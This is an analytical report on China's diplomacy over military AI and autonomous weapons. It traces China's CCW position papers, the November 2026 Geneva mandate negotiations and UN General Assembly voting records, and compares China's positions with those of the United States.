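# China's preference for UN forums over US-led coalitions on military AI

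## The forums, the terms and the question

In the week of November 16–21, 2026, governments discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen and Geneva. In Shenzhen on Thursday, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate on the security risks of AI and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). In Geneva, diplomats argued over autonomous weapons into the early hours of Saturday but could not agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

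The Geneva conference brought together the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. China's government holds that rules for military AI should come from the United Nations and from treaty bodies open to all states, like this one. It has not joined the Political Declaration, a non-binding text on the responsible military use of AI that the United States drafted in 2023 and asked other states to endorse. Yet Xi also raises AI with Trump directly, in bilateral meetings. Whether China's preference for the UN leaves room for the two countries to share useful information about the safety of their military AI depends largely on what they would share and where.

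### What the words cover

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, including software that predicts when a truck's gearbox will fail, sorts satellite pictures for an analyst, or picks out a target and attacks it. AI itself has no settled definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, uses the term in its broadest sense, to mean computing techniques that let machines solve complex problems that only human thought could solve before.

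According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, multilateral talks dealt only with autonomous weapons until recently, and the General Assembly first called for a look at other military uses of AI in a resolution of late 2024. The UN held its first informal exchanges on AI in the military domain on June 15–17, 2026, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). By then, talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for more than ten years.

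That part is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode, which detects an incoming missile and fires at it, fits the definition, and navies have had such guns since around 1980. A drone that recognizes vehicles with a neural network and dives on them also fits. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticizes existing treaties and principles for not separating the older machines from the ones that run on modern AI, although the two go wrong in different ways.

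UN talks cover only lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. On September 4, 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body of member states that discusses the subject in Geneva, agreed by consensus on a description of them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, sets out the wording. A LAWS consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together", and can identify, select and engage a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) points out that the agreement is not binding.

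States had fought over nearly every part of that description, because each part affects which weapons a future rule would cover. Bruun and colleagues describe two of the disputes as they stood in 2025. Most states wanted to drop the word "lethal". They argued that lethality results from how someone uses a weapon, and that a rule confined to lethal systems might miss weapons that injure people or wreck objects. A few states, including China, Russia, Israel and the United States, insisted on keeping the word. States also disagreed about "identifying". India, Japan and Singapore wanted a system to count only if it could identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that mentioning identification separately would narrow the range of systems covered. The September wording includes both loss of life and identification.

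That does not clearly support the narrow reading, though. Earlier drafts required a system's components to be "functionally integrated", which ties each one to the working of the weapon. Sari argues that the new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any of a dozen sensors may supply the information that leads to a strike, a sensor might meet that description merely because it could contribute. The group's chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Beijing and Washington did take the same side on "lethal", so their dispute over forums does not extend to every point of substance.

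Assurance, the last of the terms, is evidence from testing and review that a system will do what it should and nothing else. This evidence is hard to get for AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and even a perfect test record cannot rule this out. If a target-recognition program passes 1,000 independent trials without a mistake, its true error rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials), but only in conditions like those of the trials. The trials provide very little evidence about how the program will perform in fog, with a replacement camera, or against an enemy who paints decoys on rooftops. Besides test scores, assurance therefore includes judgments about which conditions to test, what counts as a failure, and who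 has the authority to hold the system back.

### Who may join, who drafts, how states decide

States can take up any of this in a UN-centered forum, in a US-led coalition or bilaterally. A UN-centered forum belongs to the United Nations or to a treaty body that the UN supports administratively, and it is open to all states or to all members of the treaty. A US-led coalition consists of the states that have joined a text Washington drafted or a partnership it convened. The UN has two rows in the table because its two main forums for this subject work by nearly opposite rules.

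| Forum | Who may join | Who drafts | How states decide | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-centered: CCW | Any state that joins the treaty; 128 have | The chair of the expert group, with amendments from members | Consensus, so one objection can block | A protocol binds the states that accept it; lesser texts do not |
| UN-centered: General Assembly | All UN member states | The states that sponsor a resolution | Vote | No; resolutions on weapons are recommendations |
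| US-led coalition | States that endorse the text | Washington, with whatever consultation it chooses | Each state endorses or stays out | Not in the case of the Political Declaration |
| Bilateral | The two governments | Both | Both must agree | As the two choose, from a spoken understanding to a treaty |

The chair of the CCW's expert group, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, handles the day-to-day drafting. From 2024 he kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states worked through it line by line. States outside the treaty can follow the work as observers, alongside international organizations and civil society groups. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes a consultation that in den Bosch held for them in January 2026. But only the treaty's members make decisions, and they do so by consensus. That rule produced the result of November 21, which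 gave states two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal force open (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The consensus rule affects how to interpret China's position, because China and the United States both belong to the CCW and each can block any text there. A government can therefore sincerely support the forum without risking having to vote down, or live under, a rule it dislikes.

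In the General Assembly no state has that protection. Bruun and colleagues report that some states like the Assembly for this reason, and because every UN member has a mission in New York but not all have one in Geneva. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on a resolution before the full Assembly does. A majority can pass the text over the objections of the strongest military powers, but those powers may then ignore it. The two UN forums therefore involve different trade-offs, and a state's support for one is weak evidence of how it will act in the other.

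States can bypass both. Bruun and colleagues cite the conventions on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing governments negotiated outside the UN. The treaties bind their members, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

A coalition text like the Political Declaration can come together faster than any of these because nobody has to win over reluctant states. A state that joins late endorses wording that others have settled, which may itself be an obstacle for a government that regards itself as Washington's equal. Talks between two governments remove that obstacle but give other states no say. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which began in 2023, fit no row of the table because they take place outside the UN and Washington does not run them.

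### What states can share

A safety exchange is any sharing between states meant to make military AI less dangerous. The term covers exchanges that vary widely in importance, and much of the confusion about whether China and the United States "cooperate" on military AI comes from treating them as equivalent.

The lightest kind of agreement is a principle. After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides accepted that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The GGE has had a similar principle since 2019, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Agreeing to a principle reveals no secrets. A principle also carries more weight when more states endorse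 it, which suits a forum with 128 or more members. But a principle provides no way to check compliance. A government can endorse human control, build what it likes, and say later that a human was involved at some earlier stage.

Incident notices and crisis contact require more. If a navy's uncrewed boat enters another country's exercise area because its software misread a chart, a call within minutes explaining that this is a fault and nobody ordered it gives the other side a reason to hold fire. The two militaries need a line that someone answers, a shared idea of which malfunctions warrant a call, and enough trust that the call does not look like a ruse. These conditions are easier to meet among a few parties. In 1988, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. But since 1986 a convention open to all states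 has required its members to report nuclear accidents that may affect other countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, a member of the UN family, passes the reports on. A UN register of AI incidents is therefore at least conceivable, though it would probably be more useful for learning from past accidents than for stopping one in progress.

Sharing testing and assurance methods would be the deepest form of cooperation. Two defense ministries might compare how they test a target-recognition program in smoke, at dusk and against decoys, including how many trials they run, what they count as a failure and who signs the release. They could do this without handing over the program itself. Still, a rival could infer from an army's list of test conditions which ones worry it. Such an exchange needs engineers more than ambassadors, and it would probably take many meetings to reach anything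 substantive. The UN forums have not come close to this so far. Bruun and colleagues judge that many of the conversations in 2025 were still exploratory, concerned with agreeing on terms and naming worries. The rolling text in Geneva did have a section on measures to ensure compliance with the laws of war, which could cover testing in general terms.

Robin Geiss, who directs UNIDIR, seems to divide the work among forums in much this way. In a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, he called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the present climate. He said countries broadly agree on the principles that the laws of war apply, that humans keep control over the use of force, and that AI stays out of nuclear command. He also suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted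 the United States and China to take it up between themselves. If they adopted it, the two governments would soon have to discuss tests, because nobody can tell whether a system has crossed a threshold without an agreed way of measuring it.

### The question

Does China's preference for UN forums rule out a safety exchange with the United States, or does it determine what form the exchange takes? The record is consistent with three answers, and each would leave different evidence.

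If China's preference for UN forums rules out direct talks with the United States, Chinese officials would turn down American proposals on the ground that the matter belongs in the UN, or would agree to talk only where every state has a seat. If the UN work and the direct talks are independent, the two governments would reach understandings whose timing and content do not depend on what China says in Geneva or New York, or on progress at the CCW. If the preference shapes the direct talks, bilateral texts would use the UN's vocabulary, stay at the level of principles that any state could sign, and avoid anything that looks like two powers writing rules for the rest.

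The last of these answers is the most plausible but also the hardest to prove. Two rivals who distrust each other would probably stop at broad principles anyway, since these commit them to little, and the result would look the same if Beijing's attachment to the UN were the cause. Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations imply different outcomes, such as China refusing an American offer that would have required it to reveal few secrets, or a bilateral text that goes further than anything China has accepted in a UN forum.

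Some gaps in the record have causes other than China. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so an exchange that China wanted to hold in the UN might fail for lack of an American partner. GCSP sees the great powers in general as reluctant to make norms together. The evidence on meetings between leaders also comes mostly from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of its own talks, and each government chooses what to include. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen has Xi speaking of human control over AI but does not mention armed forces.

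## China in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Chinese diplomats have had to be more specific in the CCW, because other delegations wanted to know which weapons China would ban and which it would keep, than in summit readouts, which contain a few lines on AI at most. They have answered in a series of papers since 2018, which are the best guide to the kind of rule China would accept.

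### The papers of 2018, 2021 and 2022

China's first definition of a lethal autonomous weapon dates from a position paper of April 2018. It consists of five features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes in the mission or controls it at any stage.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
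5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge, reads the list as requiring a weapon to have all five features to count as autonomous. The list would make little sense otherwise, because every rifle would qualify if lethality alone were enough, and even a test of lethality plus one other feature would include ordinary artillery shells, which cannot be recalled once fired.

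China's next position paper covered military AI as a whole. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted it on December 13, 2021, to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference (the treaty's members hold such a conference about every five years). Xinhua reported that Li called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. China (2021) asks governments to observe principles under eight headings, which range from strategic security to help for developing countries. It does not define an autonomous weapon or list any systems to ban.

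The passage on control is the most concrete. Weapon systems "must be under human control", and governments must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". The first duty is unconditional, but a government could meet the second even if its efforts failed. China also wants humans to bear final responsibility, operators to receive training, and armies to limit their use of AI data. It asks for "tiered and categorized regulation", which presumably means stricter rules for riskier uses, and it warns against fielding technologies too early when they may do serious harm. Much of this would fit in the Political Declaration that Washington drafted two years later.

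Other passages are about rivalry between great powers. According to these passages, major countries should not seek "absolute military advantage", and nobody should overstretch the notion of national security or put up barriers in science and technology. Chinese officials often use such phrases about American export controls. Li made the same point in person, saying that great powers above all should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post.

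In its 2021 paper, China names a "universal international regime" as the goal and multilateralism as the principle for making rules. But it also asks countries to hold policy dialogues and exchanges, and does not say that these must take place in the UN. A Chinese official could therefore cite the paper in support of talks with the Pentagon about AI.

In a 2022 working paper, China used the same five features for a new purpose, to divide autonomous weapons into two tiers. It called weapons with all five features "unacceptable" and said states should prohibit them. It considered the rest acceptable, but said states should regulate them so that humans stay involved to an "appropriate" degree. Mako found that China kept this threshold in its contributions through the 2025 sessions of the expert group.

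The two papers list almost the same features but use them differently. In 2018 a weapon needed all five to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, so one with only four fell outside the expert group's remit. Since 2022 China has included such weapons in the class and accepted that some rule should apply to them. This is a concession, though its value depends on what "appropriate" means.

### What the five features would prohibit

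A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Suppose an army sends one over a ten-by-ten-kilometer area for up to an hour. Its software compares the camera picture with a stored library of armored vehicles and air-defense radars, chooses a target and steers the munition into a dive. Nobody approves the choice, but an operator can recall the munition until shortly before impact.

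The munition has only the first of the five features, lethality. It lacks the second, autonomy, because the operator can intervene. One could argue that it is autonomous because no human picks the target, but China's wording requires that humans be absent from the entire mission. It lacks the third feature because the operator can recall it, the fourth because it looks for particular kinds of military equipment (though it sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank), and the fifth because the army fixed the software before launch. China would class the weapon as acceptable, even on the looser reading of autonomy.

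If the enemy jams the radio link and the munition carries on alone, nobody can intervene or stop it, so it arguably has three of the five features. It still falls outside the ban, but it conflicts with the 2021 paper's aim that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China does not explain in its papers how to treat such a weapon.

China's ban would cover a munition with a target library only if its makers removed the library, so that it attacked anything, and let it retrain itself in flight. Commanders are unlikely to want such a weapon. The laws of war already forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and every weapon in China's banned tier is indiscriminate by definition, so the ban would at most make an existing prohibition more specific.

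The loitering munition does count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the expert group's description of September 2026, which depends on whether an operator intervenes. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the description excludes cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack determines the particular target and the time. Nobody does that for the loitering munition. China joined the consensus on that text, so it has given up its 2018 definition as a description of the class, and the five features now serve only as a threshold for prohibition.

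If the munition dives from 500 meters at 50 meters a second, its operator has ten seconds to notice that the target is a school bus, decide what to do and send the recall order. An operator who watches twenty munitions at once may not notice at all. China's third feature concerns only whether someone could stop the weapon. The second tier covers whether a person has a fair chance of doing so, but the only standard China gives there is the word "appropriate".

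### The case against the threshold, and China's reasons for it

In the Lieber Institute essay, Mako criticizes the line as remarkably narrow and says it suits Beijing, because many of the weapons it leaves out are ones that China is developing. Such weapons might still break the law in practice if they fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded street, or cannot judge whether the expected harm to bystanders is out of proportion to the military gain. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a weapon acts largely by itself under a supervisor who could in theory have stopped it, because the supervisor, the commander and the programmer can each blame one of the others.

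Outsiders also cannot check which tier a weapon belongs to. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 36 of which requires it to review the legality of new weapons, but it reveals very little about how it does so. Mako notes that other major powers reveal similarly little.

The narrowness of China's proposed ban would matter less if the rules for all other autonomous weapons were strict. A government could reasonably prefer to regulate most autonomous weapons and outlaw only the worst. The criticism that the ban is too narrow is persuasive mainly because China has proposed so little regulation for the weapons it would still allow. It has not said how many weapons one person may supervise, or how long a munition may search for a target before someone must renew the order.

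China gives several reasons for its caution. In a working paper submitted to the CCW, China (2025) supports a "balanced approach to legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". It worries that broad bans would take away weapons it considers legitimate. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In China's view, states must first agree on what the weapons are and which of them the rules should cover. In the 2021 paper, China also insisted on every country's right to technological progress and peaceful uses, pointing out that AI serves both civilian and military purposes.

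The argument about definitions has some merit. A ban on every machine that selects and attacks targets by itself would cover the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, which hardly anyone wants navies to give up. But states can avoid this without requiring all five features. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and watches over the laws of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behavior nobody can predict, and to restrict the others. This would not ban the ship's gun, or the munition in the example if its makers had tested it well enough to know how it behaves, but the munition's users would have to accept limits.

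The argument about maturity is weaker than it was, because China has never said what would count as mature. In September 2026 the expert group settled on a description of the weapons, one of the conditions China had named. Less than two months later, China still abstained when the First Committee called for negotiations. The scope of the rules remains open, as Chinese diplomats might reply, but states usually settle the scope of a treaty by negotiating it. Requiring agreement on scope beforehand can delay negotiations for a very long time.

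### The 2025 working paper

The 2025 paper is China's most recent full statement of its view of the CCW. China wrote it for the annual meeting of the treaty's members that November and submitted it after the deadline. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Delegations skipped the general debate, so the paper had to take the place of a speech.

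Most of the paper concerns other matters. China lists its help with clearing mines in more than 40 countries since 1998, its punctual payments to the convention and its donations to help developing countries attend. Only one of the nine paragraphs discusses AI at any length. There China calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum for discussions on LAWS" and wants the expert group to achieve "substantive progress as soon as possible". It mentions neither the five features nor a legally binding instrument, although the Foreign Ministry had endorsed such an instrument, with its usual condition, only a month before. The omission suggests that the delegation was not eager for a treaty, since the conference that was to decide on one was a year away, but a paper this general is limited evidence.

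China then makes three proposals for the convention as a whole. First, states should take more responsibility for controlling their own weapons. Second, they should keep to consensus, take part as equals, and exchange more information and experience "in policy and law enforcement". Third, richer states should give more practical help. The second proposal comes closest to a safety exchange, because governments would compare their policies in a forum open to every member. Nothing in it suggests comparing test results, and it is hard to see how engineers could do so with more than a hundred delegations present.

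### How one state can stop the rest

The CCW decides by consensus and treats silence as consent. A government can therefore accept a decision without speaking for it, or stay silent and let another government's objection block one it dislikes.

In the CCW, an objection can block a meeting's agenda as well as a treaty. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), a report from a newsletter on the laws of war, describes a dispute over observers' right to speak. The European Union is an observer in the CCW and has often used its time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On November 12 and 13, 2026, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two annual meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war, unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Under Russia's terms, the chair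 would have to end the observers' session if any member complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the conditions. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

CCW members cannot settle such a dispute by a vote, as many international bodies would, and this has made new protocols hard to adopt. In 2006, according to a United Nations record, the Austrian delegate regretted that five years of work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had ended without a protocol. The last protocol the members adopted, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

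The consensus rule does not always block agreement. In 1995 the members adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Agreement was perhaps easier then because no army had yet built its plans around such lasers, as many are now doing with autonomous drones.

Russia and the United States have reason to block a protocol even though it would not bind them if they stayed out. Consenting to its adoption would give other states a standard to hold them to and make a refusal to join harder to explain. It is easier for a government to stop the text at an early stage, ideally while states are still negotiating the choice of a verb.

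### The Seventh Review Conference

In November 2026, the conference had to decide whether to allow negotiations. Since 2023, the expert group had worked under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of those elements.

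The fastest of several proposals came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which asked for a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower version on October 23 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States made its proposal in a working paper dated November 4, and the Japanese report gives its terms.

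| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029; report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These arguments have some merit, but states can also ignore a non-binding document at will, and the five-year timetable would have delayed even the finished text until 2031.

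Russia blocked the conference's agenda on Monday, November 16, and the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the preamble to a final declaration or to review how the convention was working. They spent most of the week on the mandate.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording almost hour by hour. Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's protocol. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon the draft shown in the closed meeting referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. This became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption. Around two in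 the morning on Saturday the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By then the treaty's supporters had given up any promise that the result would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

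Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The two accounts are compatible. Russia objected to the final wording on the last night, after the United States had helped to cut material from the text during that week and in the September negotiations.

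The resulting mandate runs for two years. The expert group is to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets on March 1–5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027. Its chair reports on progress to the members' annual meeting on November 10–12, and the full report is due in 2028.

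This is a small advance, because the group now has to write the document and not just assemble elements for it. But it still works by consensus, so the state that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can refuse the word "binding" in 2028. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

### What China accepted

China's role in the negotiations is unclear because the decisive bargaining took place in private and the final document does not name the states that objected. Neither Løvold nor 日本時事新聞 reports any Chinese intervention that week.

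China's acceptance is easier to establish because Beijing could have stopped the decision and did not. China agreed that the expert group should spend two more years writing an instrument and then recommend whether to make it binding. It also agreed to endorse the September elements, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes. Under these, each state should use autonomous weapons only under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against bias in data and AI models and against automation bias, which is trusting a machine's judgment too readily.

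Much of this is close to what China wrote in 2021. The phrase about stopping a weapon where feasible resembles China's request for efforts to ensure suspension and has the same weakness. The two prohibitions that the ICRC wanted are absent, as is China's proposed ban on weapons with all five features, because the group could agree only on precautions.

The outcome also matches the order of work that China has asked for since at least 2025, with the characterization of the weapons first and legal force later, so its silence is difficult to interpret. China may have been content with the compromise, or it may have been glad that Russia did the objecting. The second possibility is serious because, had Moscow and Washington given way on Schialer's proposal, China would have had to say whether conditions were now mature, in front of a majority of the developing countries whose cause it claims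 to support. Its abstention in the First Committee and silent assent in Geneva are what one would expect from a government that does not want to be seen blocking an agreement.

### China and the United States in the same room

Both governments took part in writing the September text and both let the November mandate through. Their positions compare as follows.

| Point | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
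| The CCW as a forum | The most appropriate one for autonomous weapons | Accepts it; proposed five more years of work there |
| A binding instrument | Yes in principle, once conditions are mature | No; the need is unproven |
| Weapons to ban | Those with all five features | No new prohibition |
| The word "lethal" in the description | Keep it | Keep it |
| The human role | Human control, with "appropriate" involvement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", in the Pentagon's own policy |
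| Main reason for caution | Military needs; agreement on definitions and scope comes first | Flexibility; autonomy may spare civilians |
| First Committee vote, October 2026 | Abstained | Against |
| Mandate of November 2026 | Let it pass | Let it pass |

The clearest difference between China and the United States is that China says it eventually wants the talks to produce a treaty, while the United States says it does not want one. In the near term, this difference matters less than it seems. China has set no date for a treaty, and the one it wants would prohibit almost nothing an army might wish to use, so both positions permit the same weapons.

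China calls for "appropriate" human control over weapons, while the United States calls for "appropriate" human judgment. "Control" sounds stricter, since a commander can exercise judgment when launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. But Mako reads China's practical standard as a supervisor who watches and can step in, with no duty to approve each target, an arrangement American officers would recognize. Neither government has told the other, at least in the CCW, what "appropriate" requires for a given weapon.

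Beijing and Washington therefore disagree more over legal form than over the precautions themselves. Both have already accepted, in the same UN document, that armies should be able to stop an autonomous weapon where feasible and should guard against biased data and careless trust in machines. Meeting either aim takes testing, for instance to find out how often the stop command gets through under jamming, or how many operators catch a false target when the software is usually right. The elements leave each state to test its own weapons, and the mandate for 2027 and 2028 does not require any state to share its results with a rival.

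## China in the UN General Assembly

In the CCW, China can stay silent while Russia or the United States objects. Its position is harder to hide in the General Assembly, where any member can ask for a recorded vote and the UN publishes how each country voted. Since 2023, China has not voted against any resolution on AI in weapons. It has supported those on military AI in general and abstained on those about autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

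The totals in the table run in the order in favor, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 78/241 | 164–5–8 (Nov 1, 2023) | 152–4–11 (Dec 22, 2023) | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons, 79/62 | 161–3–13 (Nov 5, 2024) | 166–3–15 (Dec 2, 2024) | Abstained* | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons, 80/57 | 156–5–8 (Nov 6, 2025) | 164–6–7 (Dec 1, 2025) | Abstained | No | No |
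| Autonomous weapons, 2026 draft | 163 in favor (Oct 2026) | – | Abstained | No | No* |
| Military AI, 79/239 | 165–2–6 (Nov 2024) | 159–2–5 (Dec 24, 2024) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Military AI, 80/58 | 163–5–5 (Nov 2025) | 167–5–5 (Dec 1, 2025) | Yes | No | No |
| AI in nuclear command, 80/23 | 115–8–44 (2025) | 118–9–44 (Dec 1, 2025) | Abstained | No | No |

The two entries with an asterisk are inferences from how the country voted in the other years.

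### Autonomous weapons

Austria and a varied group of partners sponsored the first three resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. By then more than 100 countries considered a new treaty necessary, according to Human Rights Watch (*Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty*, 2024). In 2024 the Assembly ordered consultations in New York, with what Human Rights Watch called a record number of votes (*Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024).

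Ninety-six states attended those consultations on May 12–13, 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that many of them welcomed the chance to discuss subjects such as police use of autonomous weapons and the weapons' spread to armed groups, which the CCW mostly leaves aside because it concentrates on the laws of war. China and the United States both spoke, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

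China's abstentions could simply mean it wants to keep the subject in Geneva. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum in its statement to the First Committee in October 2024, and again a year later. Russia's delegate was blunter in 2023, saying the resolution sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

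Two votes support this explanation. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and its 2024 resolution on military AI both asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report. China abstained on the first and supported the second. Autonomous weapons were already under discussion in Geneva, in a forum where China could block a decision. The rest of military AI had no such forum, so a new UN discussion of it did not compete with the Geneva talks.

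The explanation fits 2025 less well. The Assembly asked CCW members that year to complete the elements of an instrument in their expert group "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged further exchanges but ordered no new meeting in New York. A government that only wanted to protect the CCW could have voted for the resolution.

States also voted on individual paragraphs, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results. In the full Assembly, no state opposed the paragraph on further exchanges, and ten abstained. The paragraph on completing the elements and moving toward negotiations was more contentious, with five votes against and 14 abstentions. China explained its vote on the resolution to the committee. It probably abstained because of its standing condition that negotiations should wait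 until conditions are mature. It abstained again in October 2026, when the committee called for negotiations outright with the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Abstaining put China at odds with many of the developing countries it says it speaks for. The UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Brazil, Cuba, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Venezuela among its sponsors. The other abstainers that December were Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which have little in common.

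The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, so for two years it supported the Assembly's work on them more than China did. The difference between the two countries is therefore not simply that China favors the UN and the United States does not. The United States changed its vote in 2025, which Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration, while China's vote stayed the same.

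### Military AI and nuclear command

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits on responsible military AI, sponsored both resolutions on AI in the military domain. When the first passed the committee in 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China and the United States both voted for it.

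A year later the United States joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation feared a first step toward centralized global control of AI. China supported the resolution, which two American allies had written. It is evidently willing to vote for other governments' drafts, even those of American allies, if every state can take part in what follows. But the vote committed China to little, because the resolution's main result was three days of informal talks in Geneva, and no state had to change a weapon or reveal anything about one.

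In 2025, Mexico introduced a more demanding resolution on nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including any that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute for international studies, points out that no nuclear-armed state supported the text.

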